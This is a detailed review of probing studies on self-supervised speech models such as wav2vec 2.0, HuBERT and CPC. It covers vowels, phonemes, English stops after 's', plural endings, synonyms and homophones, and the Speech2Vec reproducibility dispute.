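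It is also doubtful that a correlation of 0.75 shows an articulatory layout. English has only about 15 vowels, and they all occur in both the training and the test sentences. Suppose a network gives each vowel its own average vector, and these 15 vectors are linearly independent, which is easy with 768 dimensions. A linear projection can then move them to any 15 positions, whatever their original arrangement. Some positions give exactly the right distances, because if each feature is either present or absent, the squared distance between two vowels' lists of ones and zeros equals the number of features on which they differ.

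The probe could succeed with any representation that keeps the vowels well apart, by learning from the training data where each one belongs. The same applies to the two-dimensional plot in which Orhan and colleagues recover the vowel trapezium, the standard chart of tongue positions, because they trained the probe that produced it on the same distances. The untrained network's low score shows that this does not work on every representation, presumably because recordings of the same vowel are too scattered in that network's representation. Training clearly made the vowels easier to separate. To show that the network also arranges them by articulation, one would have to train the probe without one vowel, such as the one in "bed", and check whether it puts that vowel in the right place.

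Even a correct placement could come from surface acoustics, because tongue position largely determines a vowel's two lowest resonances, so vowels with similar articulation usually sound similar. Orhan and colleagues did not compare their models with a probe trained on a spectrogram, which would have shown how much of the articulatory distance is already in the surface acoustics. The single synthetic voice adds to this concern because the probe never has to match vowels across speakers with different resonances.

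### Speech in the control data

A control model trained on audio that contains speech cannot show what a network learns without speech. The environmental-sound models were trained on 622 hours of AudioSet recordings, of which about 50 to 56 hours were speech, according to estimates by Orhan, Boubenec and King and in the later noun and vowel study. There is no similar estimate for the music model, but recorded music often includes singing, and Orhan and colleagues acknowledge that this model was also exposed to some speech.

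The fifty hours of speech left in AudioSet may be enough to affect what a network learns. In *Modeling the initial state of early phonetic learning in infants*, Poli, Schatz and colleagues (2024) trained networks on different amounts of English or Japanese. Networks trained on 1 to 4 hours did no better on their training language than on the other, but those trained on 20 hours did. The study's networks had a different design, and the speech left in AudioSet is presumably more varied and noisier than the recordings it used, so 20 hours is only a rough guide.

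This contamination probably raises a control model's score, which narrows its gap with the English model. It cannot explain why the English model still scores higher in some cases, as in the vowel test. But when a control model scores well above an untrained network, some of that gain could come from the leftover speech rather than from general hearing.

To build a cleaner dataset, Poli and colleagues combined 78 hours of animal recordings from a sound archive with 422 hours of AudioSet, and left out every clip whose labels mentioned music or human vocalisations. They then ran an automatic speech detector on the rest to remove speech that the human labellers had missed. Some speech may remain, but it is a much less likely explanation for a good score.

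### Phonemes from animal calls and rain

Poli and colleagues wanted to know what abilities an infant might be born with, and used the 500 hours of animal and environmental sound as a stand-in for evolution. They trained their network with contrastive predictive coding (CPC), a self-supervised method in which a recurrent network learns to distinguish the audio that comes next from wrong alternatives. Unlike wav2vec 2.0, the network uses only past and present sound.

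They tested it with an ABX test, which doesn't require training a probe. The network processes three short stretches of speech, A, B and X, from one speaker. A and X contain the same three phonemes, as in two recordings of "boot", and B differs only in the middle one, as in "beet". The network passes if its vectors for X are closer to those for A than to those for B. Random guessing would pass 50 percent of the time.

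| Training before the test | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 65.2% | 59.4% |
| 500 hours of animal and environmental sound | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| 500 hours of speech in 18 other languages | 93.5% | 92.1% |

Training on non-speech sound cut the average error rate from 37.7 to 7.6 percent. Training instead on the same amount of speech from the European Parliament, none of it in English or Japanese, gave an error rate less than half a point lower. On the English contrast between "r" and "l", the network trained on non-speech sound was about two points better than the one trained on speech.

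The measurement is unlikely to explain this result, because the test has no trained probe that could memorise labels. The comparison also uses equal amounts of training audio, which most others do not. However, all three recordings come from the same speaker and have the same neighbouring phonemes, so a network can pass by representing the sound precisely. It does not have to treat "boot" spoken in a deep voice and "boot" spoken in a high one as the same word.

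*Persistent and evolving encoding of phones reflects general auditory processing* (2025) tests the same non-speech network with a probe that does have to name the phoneme. The researchers compared the network with a CPC network trained on 6,000 hours of English audiobooks, and with a log-mel spectrogram, a standard record of the energy in each frequency band over time. Using 5.4 hours of audiobook speech, they trained a separate linear probe for each moment from 600 milliseconds before a phone began to 600 milliseconds after.

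In the non-speech network, the probes could identify a phone until about 400 milliseconds after it began, long after an average phone ends. This was almost as long as in the speech network. Probes on the non-speech network were less accurate than those on the speech network but much more accurate than those on the spectrogram.

The researchers also tested each probe at moments other than the one it was trained on. A probe trained on a moment shortly after the start of a phone soon stopped working, even though a probe trained on a later moment could still identify that phone. Both networks therefore keep information about a phone while changing how they encode it. The encoding was more stable in the spectrogram. Changing the encoding could help a listener keep track of the order of sounds, as in "tap", "apt" and "pat". An earlier study had found the same pattern in recordings of human brain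 activity.

The two networks differed most before a phone began, when the speech network could partly predict which phone was coming and the non-speech network barely could. The speech network also predicted phones further in advance when they came later in a word, and it retained the first phone of a word for longer. Both effects are consistent with the network having learned which sounds tend to follow one another in English words.

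The speech network had twelve times as much training audio, so some of its advantages may come from the amount of audio rather than the kind. This is a larger concern for overall accuracy than for prediction. The concern for prediction is small because it is hard to see how more rain and birdsong would teach a network which English phone comes next.

The experiment also lacked an untrained recurrent network. The researchers attribute the changing encoding to learning because the spectrogram does not show it. But even with random weights, a recurrent network carries information forward from earlier frames, which a spectrogram does not. Chrupała and colleagues found that such untrained networks can come close to trained ones on single-frame phoneme probes. Some of the 400 milliseconds could therefore come from the network's design. The design is unlikely to explain the accuracy as well, because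 the random network in Poli's study did much worse on ABX tests than the one trained on non-speech sound.

### Checking the probe's own contribution

A powerful probe can also make phoneme information look more accessible than it is. Tanibata and colleagues, who tracked phoneme scores through training, mainly used an MLP probe with a hidden layer of 256 units. For 38 phonemes and 768 features per frame, that probe has 206,630 parameters, about seven times the 29,222 in a linear probe. They therefore repeated the phoneme test without the hidden layer.

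Both the linear and MLP probes identified phonemes best from layer 5 at the end of HuBERT's first round of training and from layer 9 at the end of the second. From the first round to the second, the average F1 score in the top three layers rose from 0.56 to 0.72 with the linear probe and from 0.61 to 0.74 with the MLP. Scores in the lowest three layers barely changed with either probe.

The hidden layer added 0.05 at first and 0.02 later, so it cannot explain the rise between rounds. The shrinking difference also suggests that phoneme information in these layers became easier to extract linearly, although each figure comes from a single training run.

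Like selectivity, this check is about the probe and cannot separate phonemes from the sounds that accompany them, because a linear probe can use an acoustic cue just as an MLP can. In Tanibata and colleagues' data, an almost untrained network already scores 0.18 on phoneme identity, where random guessing among 38 phonemes would give less than 0.03. They had no non-speech model of the same design, as they point out, so it is unclear how much of the later rise requires training on speech.

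### Why the results seem to disagree

Orhan and colleagues describe their non-speech models as poor at phonemes, while Poli and colleagues were surprised by how good theirs was. This is partly because they emphasise different comparisons. Orhan and colleagues focus on how far the control models fall short of an English model, and the CPC studies focus on how far a non-speech model exceeds random weights or a spectrogram. Both can be true of the same model. In the CPC experiment with trained probes, the non-speech network scored above the spectrogram and below the speech network.

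The tests also differ in how much error they tolerate. A classifier gets a frame right whenever the correct phoneme has the highest score, however narrowly. An ABX comparison is correct if X is even slightly closer to A than to B. The vowel test counts every error in every distance, including distances between recordings of the same vowel, which have a target of zero. The same vectors could therefore give high accuracy on the first two tests and a low correlation on the third.

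The scores are also on different scales and do not measure the same ability. Poli's untrained network scored 62.3 percent, about a quarter of the way from guessing to perfect performance. The untrained wav2vec 2.0 model's correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4 percent of the variation in vowel distances.

The models also differ in architecture and training data. CPC networks are recurrent and process sound in order, while wav2vec 2.0 uses context from the whole recording. The work on random weights shows that this difference alone can change how well phonemes can be decoded. The non-speech models trained on 500 to 622 hours of audio, while the speech-trained models they were compared with used 500 to 7,000 hours.

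De Heer Kloots and colleagues tested the environmental-sound model from Orhan's group on natural Dutch recordings. They took 50 examples of each of 37 phones from one speaker, trained a projection to separate the phones, and measured how tightly each phone clustered in new examples. They measured clustering because classifier accuracy can miss small differences between stages of training. Models trained on Dutch speech formed clearer clusters than the environmental-sound model, so the advantage of speech training does not depend on synthetic voices or on articulatory distances.

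On most of the linguistic tests, a Dutch wav2vec 2.0 model began to outperform the environmental-sound model only after around 10,000 training steps. The Dutch model's match with simple acoustic features rose sharply over the same period and then levelled off. This suggests that early training mostly teaches a network to describe sound in general, and that training on speech in particular starts to make a difference later.

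### General hearing and knowledge of a language

These results support a distinction between distinguishing speech sounds well and learning the phonemes of a language. Training on non-speech sound gives a network much of the ability to distinguish speech sounds. Like speech, many natural sounds contain resonances, bursts of noise and abrupt onsets, and a network that learns to predict these sounds will represent the same features in speech. Animal calls may be especially helpful because many animals also produce sound with a vocal tract.

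A network can learn to group sounds into phonemes only through exposure to a language, because phonemes depend on which differences distinguish words. English uses the difference between "r" and "l" to distinguish "right" from "light", but Japanese does not use this difference. A network trained on rain and birdsong cannot learn which differences matter in English. When a probe decodes English phonemes from such a network, the categories come from the researcher's labels, and the network supplies only a description of the sound detailed enough for the probe to use.

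The effect of learning from speech appears in tests that depend on the language. The speech-trained CPC network predicted upcoming phones, and in Poli's experiments networks became better at telling apart the sounds of their training language than those of the other language. Training first on animal and environmental sound slightly slowed this specialisation. After 500 hours of speech, networks that had started from random weights made 16.5 percent fewer errors on their own language than networks trained on the other language, compared with 11.9 percent fewer for the pretrained networks. The pretrained networks were also slightly less accurate overall, which Poli and colleagues suggest may be because some of their units were still devoted to non-speech sounds.

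## English stop consonants: telling a phoneme from its neighbouring sounds

Sounds that belong to the same phoneme usually resemble each other. An exception in English is the *p* in "speak", which sounds much like the *b* in "beak", though dictionaries and most linguists class it with the *p* in "peak". *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (Martin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) used this mismatch to test whether HuBERT represents phonemes as well as sounds. But "speak" also contains an *s*, and a probe could sort the words correctly just by detecting the *s*.

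### Aspiration and the p in "speak"

To say a *p* or a *b*, a speaker closes the lips and then releases the air behind them. In "peak", the vocal folds start to vibrate some time after the release. This delay is called voice onset time, and the breath that escapes during it is called aspiration. In TIMIT, a collection of sentences read by American speakers, voice onset time averages 49.6 milliseconds for a *p* at the start of a word and 19.4 milliseconds for a *p* after *s*, according to *Generative Adversarial Phonology*.

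An English *b* at the start of a word has a short delay too. In the late 1960s, Davidsen-Nielsen's *English Stops After Initial /s/* measured the release and aspiration of stops in 216 recorded words. Release and aspiration lasted about 80 milliseconds for *p*, *t* and *k*, 30 for *b*, *d* and *g*, and 20 for the stops after *s*. Davidsen-Nielsen also cut the *s* off words such as "spat" and "score" and asked 32 listeners to write down what they heard. In 92 percent of cases they wrote a word with *b*, *d* or *g*, such as "bat" or "gore".

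The case for calling the sound a *p* anyway is less clear than the spelling suggests. No English word begins with *sb*, so no word differs from "speak" only in having a *b* in place of the *p*. Monpeán González (2006) reviews the dispute in *The phonological status of English oral stops after tautosyllabic /s/*. Listeners rate "spill" as more similar to "pill" than to "bill", which favours *p*. Some children who haven't yet learned standard spelling write "sbek" for "speak", which favours *b*. Other linguists assign the sound to neither phoneme, and several suspect that adults choose *p* because of the spelling. The phonemic label in this experiment is therefore a reasonable convention, and a network that doesn't follow it has not necessarily failed to learn a fact about English.

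### The confound class

Martin and colleagues took their recordings from a database of 26,793 words and 9,592 invented words, all spoken in isolation by one person. For each stop consonant, they averaged HuBERT's frames across the whole sound. They trained two linear probes on the same averaged vectors, grouped differently for each probe.

| Probe | Class 1 | Class 2 | Confound class |
|---|---|---|---|
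| Phonemic | "peak", "speak" | "beak" | "sneak", "steak" |
| Phonetic | "peak" | "speak", "beak" | "sneak", "steak" |

They did the same for *t* and *d* and for *k* and *g*, and averaged the results.

Without the confound class, a probe could solve the phonemic task with the rule "aspirated, or preceded by *s*". Martin and colleagues list three ways the *s* in "speak" could affect the vector for the *p*, even though that vector covers only the *p*. Speakers overlap the movements for neighbouring sounds (coarticulation), so the *s* changes how the *p* sounds. The earliest frames of the *p* may also contain the end of the *s*, and the network's layers combine information from neighbouring frames.

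The confound class consists of other sounds that follow *s* and precede a vowel, here *k*, *t*, *l*, *m*, *n* and *w*. For each recording, the probe scores the three classes and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose it has only two cues, *a* for aspiration and *s* for a preceding *s*, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if not. "Peak" is then (1, 0), "beak" is (0, 0), and both "speak" and "sneak" are (0, 1). Whatever weights the probe learns, it must put "speak" and "sneak" in the same class, so a simple rule based on these two cues will get one of them wrong.

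It does not block a slightly longer one. Add a cue *L*, equal to 1 if the sound is a stop made with the lips, as both *p* and *b* are. A linear probe could then compute

- class 1 score = 2a + 2s
- class 2 score = L
- confound score = 3s − 2L

| Word | a, s, L | Class 1 | Class 2 | Confound | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| peak | 1, 0, 1 | **2** | 1 | −2 | class 1 |
| speak | 0, 1, 1 | **2** | 1 | 1 | class 1 |
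| beak | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | **1** | −2 | class 2 |
| sneak | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | **3** | confound |

All four choices are correct, but the three cues don't show that "peak" and "speak" share a phoneme. The probe has learned from the training labels that a lip stop after *s* goes in class 1. This rule has no exceptions at the start of an English word, so relying on it there never causes an error.

Later work makes it likely that these cues are available separately. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, studied the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and a related model, WavLM. They computed a direction for each feature of the preceding sound, such as whether it is strident, as *s* is:

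v = average of h when the previous sound is strident − average of h when it is not,

where h is the vector from the middle frame of the current sound. Directions for the previous sound were nearly at right angles to those for the current one. A linear probe can therefore read "follows a hissing sound" and "is a lip stop" from a single frame without mixing them up. Martin and colleagues tested the smaller base model, but it was trained in the same way.

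### Models, layers and scores

Martin and colleagues compared a HuBERT model trained on LibriSpeech with one trained on non-speech recordings from AudioSet and one with random weights. They probed all seven convolutional and twelve Transformer layers, and used a log-mel spectrogram with 80 frequency bands as an acoustic baseline.

They measured AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random member of one class above a random member of another. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They calculated AUC on held-out recordings for each pair of classes and averaged the three values, weighted by class size.

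They plot the scores by layer but do not list them. In all three networks, both probes clearly went from near chance to high scores within the first several convolutional layers, then dipped in the last ones. In the Transformer layers, the speech and non-speech models were both close to perfect, while the random network did much worse, though better than chance.

Scores this high could hide differences between the models, so Martin and colleagues repeated the test on shorter vectors. They kept only the directions in which a model's vectors vary most, and chose the number of directions with four control tasks. The probe should succeed at telling consonants from vowels and stressed vowels from unstressed ones. It should fail to tell whether the sound four positions before or after a vowel is a consonant. The number they chose maximised

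S = sum over layers of (P₁ + P₂ − N₁ − N₂),

where the P terms are AUC scores on the tasks that should succeed and the N terms are those on the tasks that should fail. This left 16 numbers per sound for the speech and random models and 8 for the non-speech model. The spectrogram kept all 80.

With the shorter vectors, the speech model outperformed the other two. It did better on the phonemic task than on the phonetic one from its late convolutional layers to its early Transformer layers, and its performance on the phonetic task gradually caught up in later layers.

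Martin and colleagues conclude that HuBERT represents both kinds of distinction, even before the first Transformer layer. They attribute this success partly to training on speech and partly to the network's high-dimensional architecture. The speech model's advantage on shorter vectors supports the claim that training contributes, but it does not show that training produced phoneme representations, because a speech-trained network may also represent the preceding *s* more clearly.

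The early layers are better evidence against the *s* shortcut, because each convolutional output covers at most 25 milliseconds of sound. But a stop after *s* lasts only about 90 milliseconds, going by Davidsen-Nielsen's averages of 70 for the closure and 20 for the release. That is four or five frames, so a single frame that overlaps the *s* would make up about a fifth of the average across the stop. Most of the other frames are nearly silent, so even a little hiss would stand out.

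### Other cues that could solve the task

Martin and colleagues were surprised that the random and non-speech models did better on the phonemic task than on the phonetic one, even though neither had much opportunity to learn English phonemes. They suggest that their one speaker may have had unusual voice onset times, which would make "speak" and "beak" less alike than expected. They also accept that confounds may remain.

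Pitch is a good candidate for a surface cue that a probe could use. Monpeán González cites measurements showing that a vowel starts at nearly the same pitch after the *p* of "speak" as after an aspirated *p*, and at a lower pitch after a word-initial *b*. Pitch therefore divides the words exactly as the phonemic label does. Whalen, Abramson and colleagues (1993), in *FO gives voicing information even with unambiguous voice onset times*, found that listeners use pitch even when the timing alone identifies the consonant. The confound class does not rule this out, because a probe can use pitch to separate "peak" and "speak" from "beak", and other features to recognise "sneak".

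Differences in stress may have made the phonetic task harder than it should be. The database marks phonemes but not aspiration, so Martin and colleagues treated every word-initial *p* before a vowel as aspirated. But the *p* in "potato" comes before an unstressed vowel, and *Generative Adversarial Phonology* shows that in TIMIT the voice onset time in this position can be as short as it is after *s*. Such a *p* is easily confused with the one in "speak", and this confusion counts as an error only in the phonetic task.

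Duration could also help distinguish a stop after *s* from a word-initial *b*. In Davidsen-Nielsen's recordings, the closure lasted about 70 milliseconds after *s* and 100 for a word-initial *b*. Averaging over frames removes the number of frames from the vector, but the average still depends on the proportion of closure to release.

Whole-word recognition is a smaller concern because each word occurs only once in the database. "Speak" cannot appear in both the training and test data, though "speak" could appear in one and "speaks" or "speaker" in the other. Martin and colleagues shortened the vectors partly to exclude information about word identity. But their negative controls concern sounds four positions away, so they do not show that the shorter vectors lost information about an *s* immediately before the stop.

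A more basic problem is that words like "speak" may be too rare to affect the score much. In the TIMIT data, only 533 of 5,463 word-initial *p*, *t* and *k* sounds, about a tenth, followed an *s*. Suppose the proportion is similar here, and a probe ranks every "peak" word above every "beak" word but places the "speak" words at random. Its AUC for these two classes would be

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95,

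although it has learned nothing about the words that the experiment is about. A separate score for the "speak" words would settle this, and Martin and colleagues do not report one.

### What a further control would need

To rule out the longer rule, a control class needs lip stops that follow *s* but count as *b*. English has none at the start of a word, which is why the *p* in "speak" is ambiguous. Some occur after a prefix, as in "disband" and "disburse", and the other stops have similar words, such as "misdeal" and "disgrace". A probe that assigns every stop after *s* to *p*, *t* or *k* would get these wrong. The comparison words should also have a prefix or a similar first syllable; otherwise the probe could rely on the stop's position in the word.

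Pairs of phrases avoid the prefix but may be too hard to tell apart. When Davidsen-Nielsen played recordings of "Thanks, Stan, that'll be all", listeners identified the sentence correctly only 58 percent of the time and otherwise heard "Dan". If people can barely hear the difference, a probe's failure to detect it would be weak evidence about how a model represents phonemes.

A researcher could also train the probe only on "peak" and "beak" and then test it on "speak", so that it gets no labelled examples of stops after *s*. A probe that relies on aspiration should classify the stop in "speak" as *b*, as Davidsen-Nielsen's listeners did. A classification of *p* would be more interesting, provided the researcher had first equalised the pitch of the recordings.

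The same probe could test the effect of context directly. Monpeán González describes an experiment in which listeners heard a syllable as "ba", but heard its consonant as *p* when the experimenters added the noise of an *s* in front. With a speech model, one could splice an *s* onto the start of a recording of "beak" and see whether the probe's output changes. The stop would be identical in both versions, so only the context could change the result.

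*Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (2026) took a related approach to lexical tone, the use of pitch to distinguish words, by placing gradually varied tones in different contexts. The embeddings of a wav2vec 2.0 model without fine-tuning showed no sensitivity to context, although probing classifiers detected some.

### Plural and verb endings

Gauthier and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the HuBERT experiment, later looked for a sound pattern that covers several sounds. The English ending *-s* is pronounced as a *z* in "dogs", an *s* in "cats" and an extra syllable in "dishes", depending on the last sound of the base word. The same rule applies to verbs, as in "runs" and "jumps".

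They tested layer 8 of wav2vec 2.0, both directly and through a linear "word probe" that reduces each frame from 768 numbers to 32. They trained this probe to give frames from the same word similar vectors and frames from different words dissimilar ones. It received no labels for plurals or verb forms. To test for a shared pattern, they used analogies such as

predicted "cheeses" = "shirts" − "shirt" + "cheese",

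and ranked 334,008 recorded words by their closeness to the prediction. A rank of 0 is perfect, and a random pair in place of "shirt" and "shirts" gave an average of 94,306.

They also tried "false friends", pairs such as "beside" and "besides" or "though" and "those", which differ by the sound that can separate a noun from its plural or two forms of a verb, but are not related in either way.

| Pairs | Mean rank, wav2vec 2.0 | Mean rank, word probe |
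|---|---|---|
| Nouns and plurals | 6.7 | 1 |
| False friends of plurals | 76 | 8.4 |
| Verbs and *-s* forms | 37 | 7.9 |
| False friends of verb forms | 66 | 8.7 |

With the word probe, sound-alike endings worked nearly as well as real ones. Noun pairs also predicted verb forms, and pairs ending in *z* predicted words ending in *s*. The apparent "plural" direction therefore mostly represents a sound pattern.

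These analogies alone do not show that the pattern is abstract. If the prediction for "lips" only adds some hissing sound to "lip", the nearest real word is still "lips", because English has no word "lipz". Gauthier and colleagues therefore found 35 base words with two possible continuations. For example, "bay" can become "bays", which follows the rule, or "base", which does not. If the vector from "lip" to "lips" only added an *s*, applying it to "bay" should point to "base". For most of the 35 items, every prediction was closer to the word that follows the rule.

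They checked several other explanations. The main results held when they used single sounds instead of whole-word averages, and in about five hours of recordings that neither the model nor the probe had trained on. But that test set was so small that only one suitable plural, "hearts", occurred in it at least five times.

All the rule-following words in the forced choice end in *z*, so the vectors might simply favour *z*. Gauthier and colleagues reply that the same vectors predict words ending in *s* about equally well, but this is weak evidence because those words have no competitor ending in *z*. Vowel length could also explain the result, since English vowels are longer before a *z* than before an *s*, and they use a similar argument against it. But the vowel in "bay" is already long, so the prediction may start closer to "bays" than to "base", whatever the difference vector adds. Recordings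 of "bays" and "base" with vowels of equal length would remove this advantage.

Gauthier and colleagues did not test an untrained network or one trained on another language. They suggest using non-English models to find out whether the pattern depends on exposure to English.

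## Synonyms, near homophones and homophones

"Dog" and "hunting dog" are a poor test of meaning because they share both sense and sound. Synonyms and near homophones share only one. "Big" and "large" mean nearly the same thing but have no phoneme in common, while "dripping" and "drilling" differ by one phoneme and are unrelated in meaning. If a model's representations depend more on meaning than on sound, "big" should be closer to "large" than "dripping" is to "drilling". Homophones such as "ate" and "eight" have the same phonemes, so a model can distinguish them only by the surrounding words or by slight differences in pronunciation.

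Researchers can compare such pairs without training a probe by measuring distances between a model's own vectors. This avoids the risk that a probe memorises labels, but nothing filters out information about how the words sound.

### Comparing synonyms with near homophones

In 2024, *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* compared synonyms with near homophones in six models: the base and large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, WavLM-Large, and the multilingual XLS-R-300M. The words came from LibriSpeech audiobooks. Choi, Pasad and colleagues counted two words as synonyms if they shared a WordNet synset, and as near homophones if the edit distance between their phoneme transcriptions, divided by the length of the longer one, was at most 0.4. Only about one in a thousand random pairs was that close.

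For comparison, they also used random pairs, pairs of recordings of the same word, and pairs of different words from the same speaker. They drew 10,000 spoken words at random and repeated the whole procedure five times.

In most of the tests they cut each word out of its recording before running the model, so that neighbouring words could not affect the result, and averaged the frames. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Vectors in these models crowd together in one direction, so even unrelated words can have a cosine close to 1. Choi, Pasad and colleagues therefore reported

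normalised similarity = average cosine for the pair type − average cosine for random pairs.

Near homophones were more similar than synonyms in every layer of all six models. Synonyms were still more similar than random pairs. The study gives the values only as curves, so the exact size of the gap is unclear. Differences between speakers do not explain the gap, because the results were nearly identical when the researchers analysed five speakers separately.

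The curves for synonyms, near homophones and repeated words also rose and fell together across layers. Choi, Pasad and colleagues conclude that the same layers are best at encoding both sound and meaning, but the normalisation may be partly responsible. Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared part with squared length c² and an individual part of length 1, at right angles to it. If the individual parts of two words have a cosine of s, and those of random pairs average 0, then

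normalised similarity = (c² + s)/(c² + 1) − c²/(c² + 1) = s/(c² + 1).

A pair with s = 0.5 would score 0.25 in a layer where c² is 1, but only 0.05 where c² is 9. All the curves would drop together even though the words resembled each other just as much. The order of the curves within a layer would stay the same, so this doesn't affect the main finding.

Loosely matched pairs probably lower the synonym score. For example, "study" and "take" count as synonyms because they share one of the 16 synsets that contain "study", even though they rarely mean the same thing. An isolated recording has no context to show which sense applies.

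Other pairs are similar in both sound and meaning. "Cab" and "taxicab" share a synset and a spoken syllable. "Dog" and "dogs" are related in meaning, but their normalised edit distance is 0.25, so they would count as near homophones under the stated rule. The study does not mention removing either kind of pair. The comparison would be worth repeating with synonyms that share few phonemes and near homophones that are unrelated in meaning.

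A test across languages also fails to separate meaning from sound. Choi, Pasad and colleagues paired English words with words from six other languages, including Spanish and Polish. Near homophones were again closer than synonyms, but synonyms were closer than random pairs, even in WavLM-Large, which was trained only on English. They suggest that speech models might have a limited ability to translate. Cognates, which sound alike in both languages, seem a likelier explanation.

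### Why "semantic token" is a misleading name

The word-pair results matter for systems that connect speech to large language models. These systems often convert a recording into a sequence of discrete symbols called tokens. A common method is to cluster the frame vectors of a model such as HuBERT and use the cluster numbers as tokens. Researchers often call these "semantic tokens" to distinguish them from the "acoustic tokens" of audio compression software, which also preserve details such as the speaker's voice.

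But clustering groups vectors by distance, and distances in these models depend more on sound than on meaning. The resulting tokens may be good at recording what someone said rather than who said it, even if the vectors for "big" and "large" are far apart.

*Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) checked this in four speech tokenizers. EnCodec and DAC learned only to compress and reconstruct audio. MIMI, the tokenizer of the dialogue system Moshi, also learned to imitate WavLM in its first set of tokens. MIMO learned to reconstruct audio and to transcribe speech together with a language model.

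All four tokenizers encode sound in stages. The first stage replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a list called a codebook, the next does the same with the remaining error, and so on. Shi and colleagues added up the stages one by one and measured distances between word pairs chosen by the 2024 rules. In all four, near homophones were closer than synonyms. From the early or middle stages onwards, synonyms in EnCodec and DAC were often no closer than random pairs.

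Shi and colleagues then asked whether the tokenizers represent speech production or merely similar sounds. In MRI films of people speaking, they measured the width of the airway at 120 points between the lips and the larynx. These measurements correlated with the tokenizers' vectors, including those from the part of MIMI that imitates WavLM. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the tokenizers encode real mechanisms of speech production. However, the shape of the airway largely determines the sound, so any accurate description of the sound should correlate with the measurements too. Shi and colleagues did not run the same analysis on a spectrogram, which would have shown how much of the correlation could be explained by the sound alone.

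They also compared MIMI's and MIMO's speech vectors with the text vectors of the language models that use them. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is close to 1 when words that are similar in one set are also similar in the other.

| Tokenizer | CKA, speech and text | CKA after shuffling the pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMI | 0.329 | 0.242 | 0.087 |
| MIMO | 0.122 | 0.068 | 0.054 |

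Most of MIMI's higher score remained when the speech and text vectors came from different words, so the higher score is weak evidence of shared meaning.

"Phonetic tokens" would be a more accurate name. These results do not show that systems built on such tokens fail to understand speech, because a language model can still learn what sequences of the tokens mean, much as it learns what sequences of letters mean.

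### How homophones cast doubt on Speech2Vec

Chung and Glass (2018) reported that their network, Speech2Vec, could learn word meanings from speech alone. An encoder turned the recording of one word into a vector, and a decoder used that vector to reconstruct the sound of nearby words, up to three on each side. The idea came from Word2Vec, which learns from text by predicting neighbouring words, so that words with similar contexts get similar vectors. Chung and Glass averaged the vectors for all recordings of each word, then compared the similarities between these averages with human ratings of word similarity. On 8 of 13 benchmarks, Speech2Vec beat Word2Vec models trained on transcripts of the same speech.

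Chen (2022), in *Homophone Reveals the Truth*, argued that the vectors released with this work did not come from audio. The encoder receives each word on its own, so it should give similar vectors to words that sound the same, such as "ate" and "eight". Chen tested 307 homophone pairs in the released vectors and in vectors from a reproduction of the model, both with 50 numbers per word.

| Vectors | Average cosine, homophones | Average cosine, random pairs |
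|---|---|---|
| Released | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Chen's reproduction | 0.95 | 0.77 |

In the released vectors, homophones were less similar than random pairs. The nearest neighbours of "hail" were "thunder", "blast" and "thunders". Its homophone "hale" ranked 15,253rd in those vectors but ninth in the reproduction.

Also, 1,685 of the 37,622 words in the released vocabulary do not occur in the 500 hours of LibriSpeech that Chung and Glass said they had trained on. Chen found that the vocabulary exactly matches the words that occur at least five times in the transcripts of the whole corpus, which is about twice as large. Training on audio would probably have produced a slightly different list, because it requires forced alignment, which fails on some recordings. In the alignment that Chen used, 127 of 292,367 recordings failed, enough to remove 17 words from the list.

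Chen filled in the parts missing from the available code and trained the model for 500 passes through the data. On MEN, a benchmark of word similarity, the correlation with human ratings was 0.08, compared with the 0.619 that Chung and Glass reported. On WS-353-SIM, another word similarity benchmark, it was 0.15, compared with their 0.663.

The homophones and the vocabulary are strong evidence that the released vectors came from text. Someone accidentally uploading the wrong file could explain both, but Chen also found a similar mismatch in the published evaluation. An early version of the Speech2Vec paper listed 122 word pairs in MEN that its vocabulary did not cover, whereas the transcripts of the 500 hours would have left 231 uncovered. This suggests that the scores also came from a larger corpus than the one described.

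Chen also cites two other unsuccessful attempts at reproduction, and Sayeed and Aldarmaki (2023) report in *Spoken Word2Vec* that their own attempt produced vectors based on sound rather than meaning. Together, these are stronger evidence than Chen's failed reproduction alone, since Chen might have missed a detail of the training.

Chen's 2022 paper raises the suspicion that someone fabricated the vectors with a text model. A conference version, *A Reality Check and A Practical Baseline for Semantic Speech Embedding* (Chen and Cao, 2023), says only that a text-based model may have "wrongly produced" the results. The evidence concerns where the vectors came from and cannot show anyone's intent. Chung and Glass do not appear to have published a reply.

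### Small differences in pronunciation

Chen's argument assumes that homophones sound the same, which is only approximately true. *Time and Thyme Are not Homophones* (Gahl, 2008) examined about 90,000 homophones in telephone conversations and found that frequent words such as "time" are shorter in duration than rarer ones such as "thyme".

Word structure may also affect how homophones are pronounced. Seyfarth, Garellek and colleagues (2017), in *Acoustic differences in morphologically-distinct homophones*, had 40 people read short dialogues with a friend. The dialogues contained 40 pairs such as "freeze" and "frees", matched for frequency and for their position in the sentence. In pairs ending in *s* or *z*, the stem was about 18 milliseconds longer and the final sound about 6 milliseconds longer when that sound was a suffix, as in "frees". They attribute this to the influence of the related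 word "free", whose vowel is longer. They found no significant difference for pairs ending in *t* or *d*, such as "duct" and "ducked".

Studies still disagree on the direction of this effect. Seyfarth and colleagues cite a study of conversational speech in which *s* was shorter as a suffix than as part of a simple word. Ebert, Fitzgerald and Whitfield (2025), in *Acoustic Properties of -s Related Morphemes in English*, attribute such conflicts to differences in method.

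Homophones differ in more than length. Tseng, Ernestus and colleagues (2026), in *Letters hide the truth from our eyes*, collected 14,000 recordings of 35 homophone pairs from American television news, 200 for each word. They turned every recording into a spectrogram with 50 time steps, whatever its length, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two words of each pair apart. It did better than chance for all 35 pairs. After they removed the remaining information about duration, the classifier was still right 62.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 58.1 percent for one that used duration alone.

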